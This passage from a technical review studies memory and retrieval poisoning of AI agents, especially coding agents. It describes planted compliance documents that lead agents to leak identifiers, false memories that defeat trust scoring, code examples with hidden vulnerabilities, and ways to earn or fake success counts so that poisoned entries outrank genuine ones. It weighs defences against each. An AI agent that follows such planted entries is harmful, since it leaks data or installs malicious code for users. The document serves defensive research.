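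A stolen key is also awkward to replace. Under SMSR, a new key invalidates every earlier entry, so the agent loses its history. VectorPin lets old and new keys overlap, which preserves the history but would keep forged entries valid until the operator withdraws the old key. The operator can't use the signed timestamp to tell which entries predate the theft, because the thief can sign any date.

Wanger suggests combining VectorPin with in-toto, which signs each step in a software process, such as fetching a document or splitting it into chunks. This would extend the record to earlier steps, but a poisoned page could still pass through every step correctly.

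### How an uploaded document loses its origin

Signatures can't protect a provenance label that was never attached, and many systems don't attach one. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an attack on a group of three agents that prepare company reports from a shared knowledge base. The attacker uploads one document written like a compliance policy. It might cite a real financial regulation and require reports to include customer ID numbers, which the company's actual rules prohibit.

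The document passes the content filters, and the database stores it without noting that it came from an upload. In a later session, a search returns it alongside genuine policies, and the agents follow it. The system also saves the agents' reports to the knowledge base, so the false rule can reappear in text that the company's own agents wrote. Ahad and colleagues call this sequence the Trust Laundering Chain.

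Of the 70 such documents tested, five had no effect on the main model, gpt-oss-20b. The other 65 raised the share of its outputs containing a prohibited identifier by 69 percentage points on average, and in 59 of those 65 cases the model's reasoning cited the document as an authority. Two of the four safety classifiers detected nothing, and the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final outputs, although the abstract states that all four detected nothing.

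The researchers labeled uploaded documents "external" in the database so that the record of their origin would last across sessions. When a search returned a labeled document, a simple text filter removed sentences that told the agent to include a particular field. FIDES, an earlier system, keeps such labels only until a session ends. In 101 cases where the attack otherwise worked, FIDES blocked none of the attacks in the following session, while the lasting label and filter blocked 98.

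The label and the filter should be judged separately. In another set of 55 tests, the label survived every time, but the defense blocked only 14 of 31 attacks on health records, compared with all 24 on financial reports. Two models often inferred from other medical text that they should include patient identifiers. The filter also recognizes only certain phrases, and an attacker could reword the instruction to avoid them. A coding agent would need a different rule, perhaps one that stops it from installing packages named only in external documents.

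### Keeping the origin through a summary

Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can still remove the label. If an agent reads an external document and saves its own notes, the database may record the notes as internal. Louck (2026) studies this and two similar routes in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. A trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text, which then appears to come from the tool. An attacker can also plant several entries that seem to confirm one another.

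Louck proposes permanently recording an entry's origin when the agent stores it. Anything derived from that entry inherits the least trusted origin among its sources, so notes on an untrusted page remain untrusted however the agent words them. The agent may use such notes in an answer, but it may take a consequential action based on them only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that exact action. In tests with eight models, attacks that disguised an entry's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defenses and never against this one.

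For a coding agent, the rule could prevent the installation of a package named only in an untrusted guide. It works less well against a copied vulnerability, because it checks a specific value, such as a payment's recipient, and a missing safety check has no value to confirm. Louck also assumes that the system labels every channel correctly and that an attacker cannot forge those labels.

Strict inheritance could leave a coding agent with little trusted knowledge. SetupX learns by installing public repositories, so most of its records would derive from text strangers wrote. An operator could exclude those records and lose their benefit, or rank them lower and hope the good ones are still retrieved.

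### Why a trust score failed

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured the effect of ranking untrusted entries lower in search results. The test used Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, and 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark on long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short false conversations that reused the question's wording. In one of these conversations, the user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of the correct 20.

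These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the total. With the provenance ranking turned off, they cut the share of questions answered correctly from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis also screened every memory before storing it, and it rejected none of the 360.

Aegis ranks memories with a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Trust is 0 for memories from untrusted channels and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The original weights were 0.60 for similarity (w_s) and 0.15 for trust (w_t), so a trusted memory gains 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points. An untrusted memory makes up the difference if its similarity to the question is 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 higher. The false memories were 0.32 more similar than the genuine evidence, so the ranking had almost no effect.

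Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, which raised the required similarity advantage to 0.544. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Contents of the memory | Trust ignored | Original weights | More weight on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, the only ones labeled untrusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories, plus many harmless memories labeled untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
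| No false memories, but the needed facts labeled untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The 70.0% figure overstates how well this defense works, because none of the harmless memories labeled untrusted contained an answer. Ranking them lower removed distractions along with the poison. When the facts needed for the answers were labeled untrusted, none of them reached the model, and it usually declined to answer.

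The higher trust weight filtered out genuine content more than poison, although Karunanidhi describes it as shutting out untrusted content altogether. In the first experiment, false memories still filled 8.8% of the places in the search results, down from 20%, because they closely matched the questions. Genuine facts with the same label matched less closely and disappeared from the results.

The paper concludes that no weight would work under these conditions, though it tested only two. A weight between them might be just enough to overcome the poison's advantage of 0.32. But it would still rank an untrusted fact below any trusted memory within about 0.32 of it in similarity, and a store on one subject may hold many such memories. The experiment used chat histories and one memory system, so the exact figures may not apply to code. A coding agent still faces a similar problem, because public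 documentation and code come through untrusted channels and often contain the answer it needs.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, but has not tested the idea. The limit would keep some outside knowledge available and stop poisoned entries from filling the results. It might not stop a single poisoned entry. If SetupX supplied three records and allowed one from an untrusted source, that one could be poisoned. CodePoisonRAG's planted functions usually succeeded as one of three examples.

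A system can also show an entry's origin to the model instead of using it only for ranking. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compares ways of storing long histories. One memory system stored statements from third parties as claims, with the name of whoever made them, and resisted every planted instruction in 42 trials. Systems that rewrote such claims as plain facts did not resist all of them. The trials covered only 14 different questions, so the first system's true failure rate could still be nearly one in five. A coding agent using this approach would store "a forum user claims that this package fixes the conflict" instead of "this package fixes the conflict".

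### Tracing and removing bad entries

Zhou and colleagues can remove all the synthetic noise from SetupX's store with one database command, which deletes every entry whose identifier begins with "noise_". An attacker would not label bad entries this way, so someone would first have to find at least one of them. An operator would then have to select entries by something the attacker could not easily disguise, such as the account that wrote them or the document they came from.

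Investigators may not suspect the knowledge base when an agent fails. Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods for explaining agent failures to 64 cases in which a planted document had caused the failure. One method attributed every failure to the model, another attributed half of them to the model, and the third was inconclusive. Retraining the model in response would leave the planted document in place.

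Session logs can help distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly behaved model if they record what each agent retrieved. Investigators can then remove a retrieved document and run the task again to see whether the bad behavior persists. The researchers argue that logs cannot make this distinction, but their own logs recorded what each agent retrieved.

The researchers' own test first runs the task three times to confirm that the harm occurs in most runs. It then removes one entry at a time, starting with those that searches return most often, and runs the task three more times after each removal to guard against a lucky result. The first entry whose removal stops the harm is the suspect.

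The test found the planted document in 21 of 25 attacks. Ahad and colleagues report 87.5% because they exclude one case in which the harm did not recur. In the other three misses, gpt-oss-20b continued to include patient identifiers after the document was gone. The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. These figures come from the last of six rounds, and the researchers adjusted the test between rounds. In earlier rounds, the test found 76% to 84% of the planted documents, and two of those rounds produced one false alarm each.

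Removing entries one at a time can fail to reveal the cause when several planted entries can each produce the harm, because the remaining ones still produce it. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Even when the test finds an entry that caused the harm, that entry may be sound and the agent may have misapplied it. A log of the entries included in each prompt would greatly reduce the work. If SetupX gave the agent three records before a bad installation, investigators could start with those three instead of searching all 600.

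When an operator finds a bad entry, they can use its provenance to find related ones. They can list everything from the same account, document or run, then look for records that the agent wrote after reading the bad entry, since those records may repeat its mistake.

Merged records are harder to clean. When SetupX combines advice from a bad record and a genuine one, deleting the merged record also deletes the genuine advice. If the operator has kept the originals, the software can rebuild the merged record without the bad one. *MoM* (2026) describes a suitable memory structure, in which the agent's current knowledge sits on top of a ledger of where each item came from.

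An operator who can't identify every bad entry can only roll the store back to an earlier date. Karunanidhi could return the test memory to its exact clean state because the software had recorded the identifier of every false memory it added, but a real operator has no such list. Sharma recommends a tamper-evident log of all writes, which would allow a rollback. However, a rollback also removes the good entries added since the chosen date.

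The operator needs a log that links each code change to the entries the agent had read, so that reviewers know which changes to check for flaws that remain after the cleanup.

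## Telemetry: weighting entries by their results

A log of what the agent read before each step can also show which entries tend to help. SetupX keeps three counts for each experience record: how often the system has recommended it ("hits"), how often it then helped, and how often it failed. Records with good results rank higher in later searches. This should work against honest mistakes that cause visible failures. It is weaker against a poisoned entry that also solves the user's problem, because every successful use raises its rank.

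### The delayed audit

SetupX doesn't judge advice immediately, because a fix for one package can cause a conflict that appears several commands later. It waits until the agent next searches the store, then looks back at what happened after the previous search. Zhou and colleagues describe four steps:

1. When SetupX recommends records, it notes their identifiers and the current position in the agent's history. This position is the anchor.
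2. At the next search, it extracts up to five of the steps that the agent took after the anchor.
3. A language model reads those steps and gives each record a verdict. The verdict is "success" if the agent adopted the advice and the problem disappeared or improved, "failure" if the agent adopted it and the problem remained or got worse, and "neutral" if the model can't tell.
4. SetupX adds one to the record's successes or failures. A neutral verdict changes neither.

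Suppose the agent receives the Poetry record at step 14 and searches again at step 22. The audit covers steps 15 to 19. If the agent resolves the conflict inside Poetry at step 17, that counts as a success for the record, even if the agent's commands differ from the stored ones.

Five steps may be too few. If another record recommends pip, the agent might get past the error at step 16 and hit a version clash at step 21. The audit would miss the clash and could credit the bad advice. The paper also doesn't describe an audit at the end of a run, so the fix for the last problem may never be evaluated.

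### From counts to a ranking

SetupX combines the counts with similarity in one score:

score = similarity × (1 + successes / hits) × tier factor

For a record with at least five hits, the tier factor is 1.5 if the success rate is at least 20% and 0.6 if it is below 10%. The factor is 1.0 in all other cases. An untried record has a success rate of zero.

The example Poetry record has 37 successes in 63 hits, a rate of 0.587, so its multiplier is 1.587 × 1.5, or about 2.38. An untried record has a multiplier of 1, so the Poetry record would outrank an untried record that matched the query perfectly, as long as its own similarity was above 0.42.

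The table gives the multiplier for several possible histories. The last column is a cautious estimate of the success rate, explained below.

| Successes / hits | Success rate | SetupX's multiplier | Lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0 by default | 1.00 | None |
| 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 / 5 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| 1 / 6 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.03 |
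| 1 / 11 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 5 / 5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.57 |
| 37 / 63 | 0.59 | 2.38 | 0.46 |

The formula gives odd results when there are few hits. A single success doubles a record's score, which puts it above a record with one success in five hits. A record with one success in four hits can also score higher after another failure, because the fifth hit qualifies it for the 1.5 factor and raises its multiplier from 1.25 to 1.80. One more failure then lowers the multiplier to 1.17.

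A 20% success rate seems low for a bonus. Zhou and colleagues chose the 20% and 10% thresholds because they divided the existing records roughly evenly among the three tiers, so about a third of the records must have had success rates below 10%. The advice in those records was not necessarily bad. SetupX recommends up to three records at a time, and if the agent adopts only one, the others will often get neutral verdicts. Neutral verdicts count as hits but not as successes, so they lower the rate exactly as failures do. The score never uses the failure count. The Poetry record has 15 failures, which leaves 11 hits with no clear verdict. Without those 11, its success rate would be 71%.

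A more cautious formula would use the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the raw rate. For n hits and a success rate of p, the standard Wilson lower bound is

L = (p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. One success in one hit then counts as 0.21, and 37 in 63 counts as 0.46. If SetupX used L in the term 1 + successes / hits, a single success would raise a new record's multiplier from 1 to 1.21 instead of 2. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, suggests ranking agent memories by a similar lower bound but does not test it.

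### What the noise experiment leaves open

The synthetic entries in SetupX's noisy store had no history, which gave successful genuine records a large advantage. The Poetry record, for example, would score 2.38 times as much as an equally similar copy with no history. In a store that had been in use for months, bad entries would have histories too, and some of those histories might be good.

Some genuine records lacked this advantage. Those in the lowest tier have multipliers between 0.60 and 0.66, so an untried copy would outrank them. If a third of the genuine records were in that tier, the weighting sometimes gave noise more weight than genuine records.

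No setting in the experiment turned off only the weighting, so its separate contribution is unknown. In the settings without reranking, the agent received what Zhou and colleagues call the top three "vector results". If those results were ranked by similarity alone, these settings lacked both the reranker and the telemetry, and some of the benefit credited to the reranker may have come from the telemetry.

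The reranker also receives the counts. It is instructed not to discard a record merely for having many failures, and to consider whether the earlier failures happened in similar situations. It can't judge that similarity from the telemetry, which consists of three numbers and doesn't describe the situations.

It is also unclear where the counts came from. In their README, Zhou and colleagues write only that the counts accumulated "during the experiments". If earlier runs on the 100 test repositories contributed to them, the telemetry would already reflect which advice worked on the test set. That would make both the store and the weighting look better than they would on new projects.

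Neither the paper nor the README makes clear whether SetupX computes a combined score for every record in the store and keeps the top ten, or finds the ten nearest records and scores only those. The paper describes ranking the top ten candidates by this score. The README describes the first stage as a top-N search by cosine similarity, but also lists telemetry-based boosting as a feature of the vector store.

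The difference matters if an attacker plants ten entries with a similarity of 0.90 to the Poetry error and the genuine record's similarity is 0.88. If SetupX scores only the ten nearest entries, the genuine record is never scored, so its 37 successes have no effect. Scoring the whole store would give the genuine record about 2.10, well above the planted entries' 0.90.

Ordinary noise could cause the same problem. In the noisy store, each genuine record had on average 1.75 synthetic entries with the same error signals. If those entries rank beside the originals, a record that ranked fourth in the clean store would rank between ninth and eleventh. The reranker would then choose from three or four genuine records instead of ten.

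Scoring the whole store can let a popular record displace a relevant one. A record with the Poetry record's history but a similarity of 0.45 would score 1.07, more than an untried record with a similarity of 0.95. The reranker might drop the popular record, but it can't restore a relevant one that wasn't among the ten.

### Other memories that learn from results

Zhou and colleagues mention Agent KB, EvolveR and Memp as earlier systems that organize, refine and maintain an agent's stored experience. They say these systems focus mainly on general workflows rather than specific setup errors, but they did not compare SetupX with any of them.

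*MemRL* (2026) describes a system that learns a value for each stored memory and uses it in later searches. After a task, the value Q of every memory that the agent retrieved moves toward the result r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, so recent results count for more than old ones. SetupX's counts weight all results equally, regardless of age.

In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared MemRL with Memp and with their own system, also called RoMeRL. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed on two of their benchmarks.

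| Memory | Operating-system tasks | AppWorld (tasks across several apps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.8% |
| Similarity search | 70.0% | 17.0% |
| Memp | 76.8% | 24.5% |
| MemRL | 80.8% | 31.3% |
| RoMeRL | 82.4% | 30.6% |

On AppWorld, similarity search did worse than no memory, while the two systems that learned values did better. This supports weighting entries by results as well as similarity, but the systems also differ in what they store and how they write it. The agents went through the tasks ten times, which gave their memories far more feedback than a coding agent's would get from problems it sees only once.

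The learned values in *MemRL* correlate strongly with task success (r = 0.861). The success rate was 21.5% in the lowest range of values and 88.1% in the highest. Some correlation is expected, because the values are learned from task results, and a memory used on easy tasks will have a high value whether or not it helps. About 12% of the memories in the highest range came from failed runs. *MemRL* interprets these as useful near misses, but some could be bad memories that received credit by accident.

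### New entries start from zero

A genuine new record has the same counts as a newly planted one. This cold-start problem is common. On Yang and colleagues' operating-system tasks, the share of MemRL's memories whose values had never been updated grew from about 29% to 44.9%, because the agent added memories faster than it tested them.

Testing a whole store takes a lot of use. If each search recommends three records, giving each of SetupX's 600 records five hits would take at least 1,000 searches. Yang and colleagues derive a number of results per entry that is enough to estimate every entry's success rate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

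n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / 2ε²

N is the number of entries. For 600 entries, the formula gives about 505 results per entry to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability. This guarantee is conservative, and rougher estimates could still be useful, but even the Poetry entry has only 63 hits.

Cold start is a bigger problem when a library changes. Suppose the Poetry record becomes outdated and someone adds a correct replacement. If both match the query equally well, the old record will outrank the untried one until the old record's success rate falls below 10%, which would take 308 more hits with no successes. If an attacker edited the old record after it had accumulated its successes, it would keep the same advantage unless the edit reset the counts.

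A formula that favors recent results would react much faster. With MemRL's update rule and an illustrative α of 0.2, a value of 0.59 would drop below 0.1 after eight failures. But a new entry could rise from zero to 0.59 with only four successes, so the same setting would help an attacker who could arrange a few successes.

Simsek tested how quickly simple counts respond to outdated information. One memory held facts about Czechoslovakia that were useful for the first 100 rounds of a simulation and wrong afterwards. Its success rate peaked at about 0.97 and ended at 0.17 after 3,000 rounds. It didn't fall below 0.40 until about round 300, roughly 200 rounds after the facts became wrong, even though the memory had been useful for only 100 rounds.

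Systems can also try new entries on purpose. A common method ranks each entry by the upper end of its confidence interval instead of the more cautious lower end, so an untried entry can rank high before it has any results. This lets the system test good new entries, but it gives any entry an attacker plants the same exposure.

Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off by making 10% of the initial memories noisy and running ten rounds of training. The noisy entries received an average of 3.7 updates that raised their value with plain MemRL, and 7.2 with deliberate exploration. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 78.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

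In the same test, the share of noisy entries in MemRL's store fell from 10% to about 1%. Most of that drop may be dilution by new entries. If each round added about as many memories as the first, the store would be ten times as large after ten rounds, and noise would make up 1% of it even if MemRL had removed no noisy entries.

RoMeRL reduces the problem by keeping at most four memories per task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most useful failure and the latest failure. A new memory replaces the one in its slot and inherits that memory's value. This cut the share of memories without feedback of their own to 9.0%. In the noise test, noisy entries received 2.4 positive updates on average and made up 0.15% of the final store. The agent completed 82.0% of tasks in that test.

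Inheritance would be risky in a store that strangers can influence, because a planted record that won a slot would start with the reputation of the record it replaced. The design also depends on the same task recurring, so SetupX would need to group similar errors from different projects before it could use slots.

Some evidence weighs against the worry that entries that do well early will keep all others from being retrieved. In another of Simsek's simulations, higher-scoring memories were more likely to be retrieved, and the final scores were as accurate as when retrieval was random. But the simulation gave low-scoring memories some chance of selection, while SetupX always takes the top-ranked entries.

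### Which entry deserves the credit

An entry's success rate doesn't show how often the agent would have succeeded without the entry. SetupX passed 82 of 100 repositories with no stored advice. A system that credited every retrieved entry whenever a repository passed would therefore give a useless entry a success rate of around 80%.

More data would not correct this. If v⁰ is the success rate without an entry, a is any further bias in who gets the credit, σ² is the variance of the results and n is the number of retrievals, Yang and colleagues show that the expected squared error in estimating the entry's effect is

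(v⁰ + a)² + σ²/n

More retrievals shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Yang and colleagues call the worst case the "memory-reward trap", in which a useless or harmful entry appears better than no entry.

SetupX's audit avoids part of the problem by assessing each record separately and crediting it with a success only if the agent adopted its advice. The audit still doesn't test whether the agent would have solved the problem without that advice. If two records gave similar advice, the auditing model may also fail to identify which one the agent followed. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the model's verdicts agree with human ones.

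Entries that lie close together are especially hard to tell apart by their results, because searches tend to return them together. Simsek simulated a useful memory and a nearly useless one that always appeared in the same searches. After 10,000 rounds, both had a success rate of about 0.49. Their rates differed meaningfully only when the useful memory appeared alone in at least 30% of rounds.

The same thing happened with real text and an embedding model. One memory explained how to reverse a list in Python, and another covered general list methods but did not help with reversing. Searches for Python tasks returned both, and both ended with a success rate of 0.77. A bad copy of the Poetry record could get credit for the original's successes in the same way, at least in a system that credits every retrieved entry.

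Results can also count against good advice. In another simulation, Simsek gave 30 specialist memories high usefulness but had them appear only in hard tasks, which usually failed. More useful memories then tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.33. Comparing memories only within hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, still far below the 0.89 in a simulation without this problem. A record for a difficult project such as Acme could therefore look worse than one for a project that almost always installs correctly.

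Even the 0.89 correlation took 10,000 rounds to reach. Each search in that simulation returned eight of 100 memories at random, so each memory had appeared about 800 times by then. After 2,000 rounds, or about 160 appearances per memory, the correlation was 0.66.

A direct solution is to run the task with and without an entry. *UpliftMem* (2026) does something similar for whole sets of memories. It measures how much a set improves the result and allocates extra runs where they are most likely to improve later searches. SetupX already saves a snapshot before each trial, so it could return to that snapshot and let the agent continue without the record. That would come much closer to measuring the record's effect, but it would take extra time and computation. It could also miss harm that appeared after the comparison ended.

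### Earning and faking successes

An attacker can earn successes by planting advice that works. If a copied Poetry record resolves the conflict but also installs a malicious package, the audit logs that the agent adopted the advice and the error disappeared. After five such runs, the copied record has a multiplier of 3.0 and outranks the genuine Poetry record, which has 37 successes.

Using a lower confidence bound on the success rate would not prevent this. Four successes in four hits give a lower bound of 0.51, compared with 0.46 for 37 in 63 hits. The bound guards against one lucky result, but an entry that reliably works will soon have a high bound.

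Faking the counts may be easier than earning them. Each record in a SetupX import file includes its own telemetry, and the published store of 600 records comes with the counts filled in. Anyone who shares a modified version of the file can add a record with a false count of five successes in five hits. An operator can prevent this by resetting the counts of imported records, but then the genuine ones also lose their history. Signing the counts would show who recorded them and whether anyone had changed them since, but it would not expose successes that the attacker had earned.

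An attacker can also write a claim of success into a record's text, as in the planted records in MemoryGraft. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) studies a related attack that changes only the field marking a memory as a success, a failure or a conflict. SetupX's audit gives no credit for claims in a record, but the auditing model reads steps from the agent's history, and these could include a message printed by an attacker's package saying that the problem was fixed. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether such a message would change the verdict.

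Attackers can also lower the weight of good records. In SetupX, a neutral verdict reduces a record's success rate, so an attacker can do this without making the advice fail. A genuine record with two successes in five hits has a multiplier of 2.10. Sixteen more hits without a success would lower its success rate below 10% and its multiplier to about 0.66, below that of a newly planted record. An attacker might cause this with a project that repeatedly triggers the record's error message for an unrelated reason.

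Two studies measured how outcome weighting affects deliberate poisoning, but neither used a coding agent's shared store. In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a group of agents that share memories, with an attacker controlling some of the agents. Their system raises a memory's value after success, lowers it after failure and uses the value to rank search results. It also checks memories for signs of risk when agents store, retrieve or share them.

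In a test based on AppWorld, the group completed 88.4% of tasks correctly with the full defense and 68.1% when the researchers switched off the value updates. The share of honest agents' final outputs that were wrong and came after the agent had retrieved poison rose from 0.1% with the updates to 17.4% without them. The other checks were running in both cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that learning from results can help.

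The test conditions favored the method, however, because the researchers used the benchmark's correct answers to judge success and assumed that attackers could not change the stored values. Poisoned entries that caused wrong answers therefore reliably lost value, but an entry that introduced a malicious package and left the answer correct would have gained value. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that success does not prove that every memory used had helped.

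Their system gives each memory a separate trust score that rises by 0.03 after a success and falls by 0.05 after a failure, so it takes five successes to offset three failures. This would slow an attacker whose entries sometimes fail, but not one whose entries always appear to work.

The other study, *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026), tested memories that an agent collects within a single long task. Its system scores successful actions higher than failed ones, lowers the scores of memories that the agent stops selecting, and hides low-scoring branches of the task. Across 100 scenarios, 409 of the 1,118 memories were poisoned. The attack compromised the largest share of critical reasoning steps when the agent kept its whole history in view. The share was smaller with a tree-shaped memory without scores, and smallest with the full scored system, at 41.9%.

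The scores helped, but more than 40% of critical steps were still compromised. The test used a much higher share of poison than most attackers could plant in a large store, so that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Each scenario covered only one task, so the test also provides little evidence about reputations that build up over months.

### Working code with a security hole

For a store of code examples, the obvious measure of success is whether the finished program passes its tests. By that measure, CodePoisonRAG's log-file function would count as a success in every program it was copied into, because functional tests don't detect its flaw.

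Dao and colleagues recognize this limit in their system. Its scores estimate whether a memory is useful, not whether it is correct, so misleading information can keep a high score if it contributes to actions that appear to succeed.

Developers could include security in the definition of success, for example by scanning each finished program and withholding credit if the scanner finds a flaw. The counts would then be as reliable as the scanner. If it missed the altered path check in one program, it would probably miss it in the next, and the planted function would collect successes that made it look safe.

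Reports of real vulnerabilities would be better evidence, but they may arrive months after the audit. By then, the planted function might have ten successes in ten hits and a multiplier of 3.0 under SetupX's formula. Recording the vulnerability as one more hit without a success would lower the multiplier only to 2.86. A confirmed vulnerability should therefore remove the example from search results regardless of its counts. The operator should then check the other ten programs for the same flaw.
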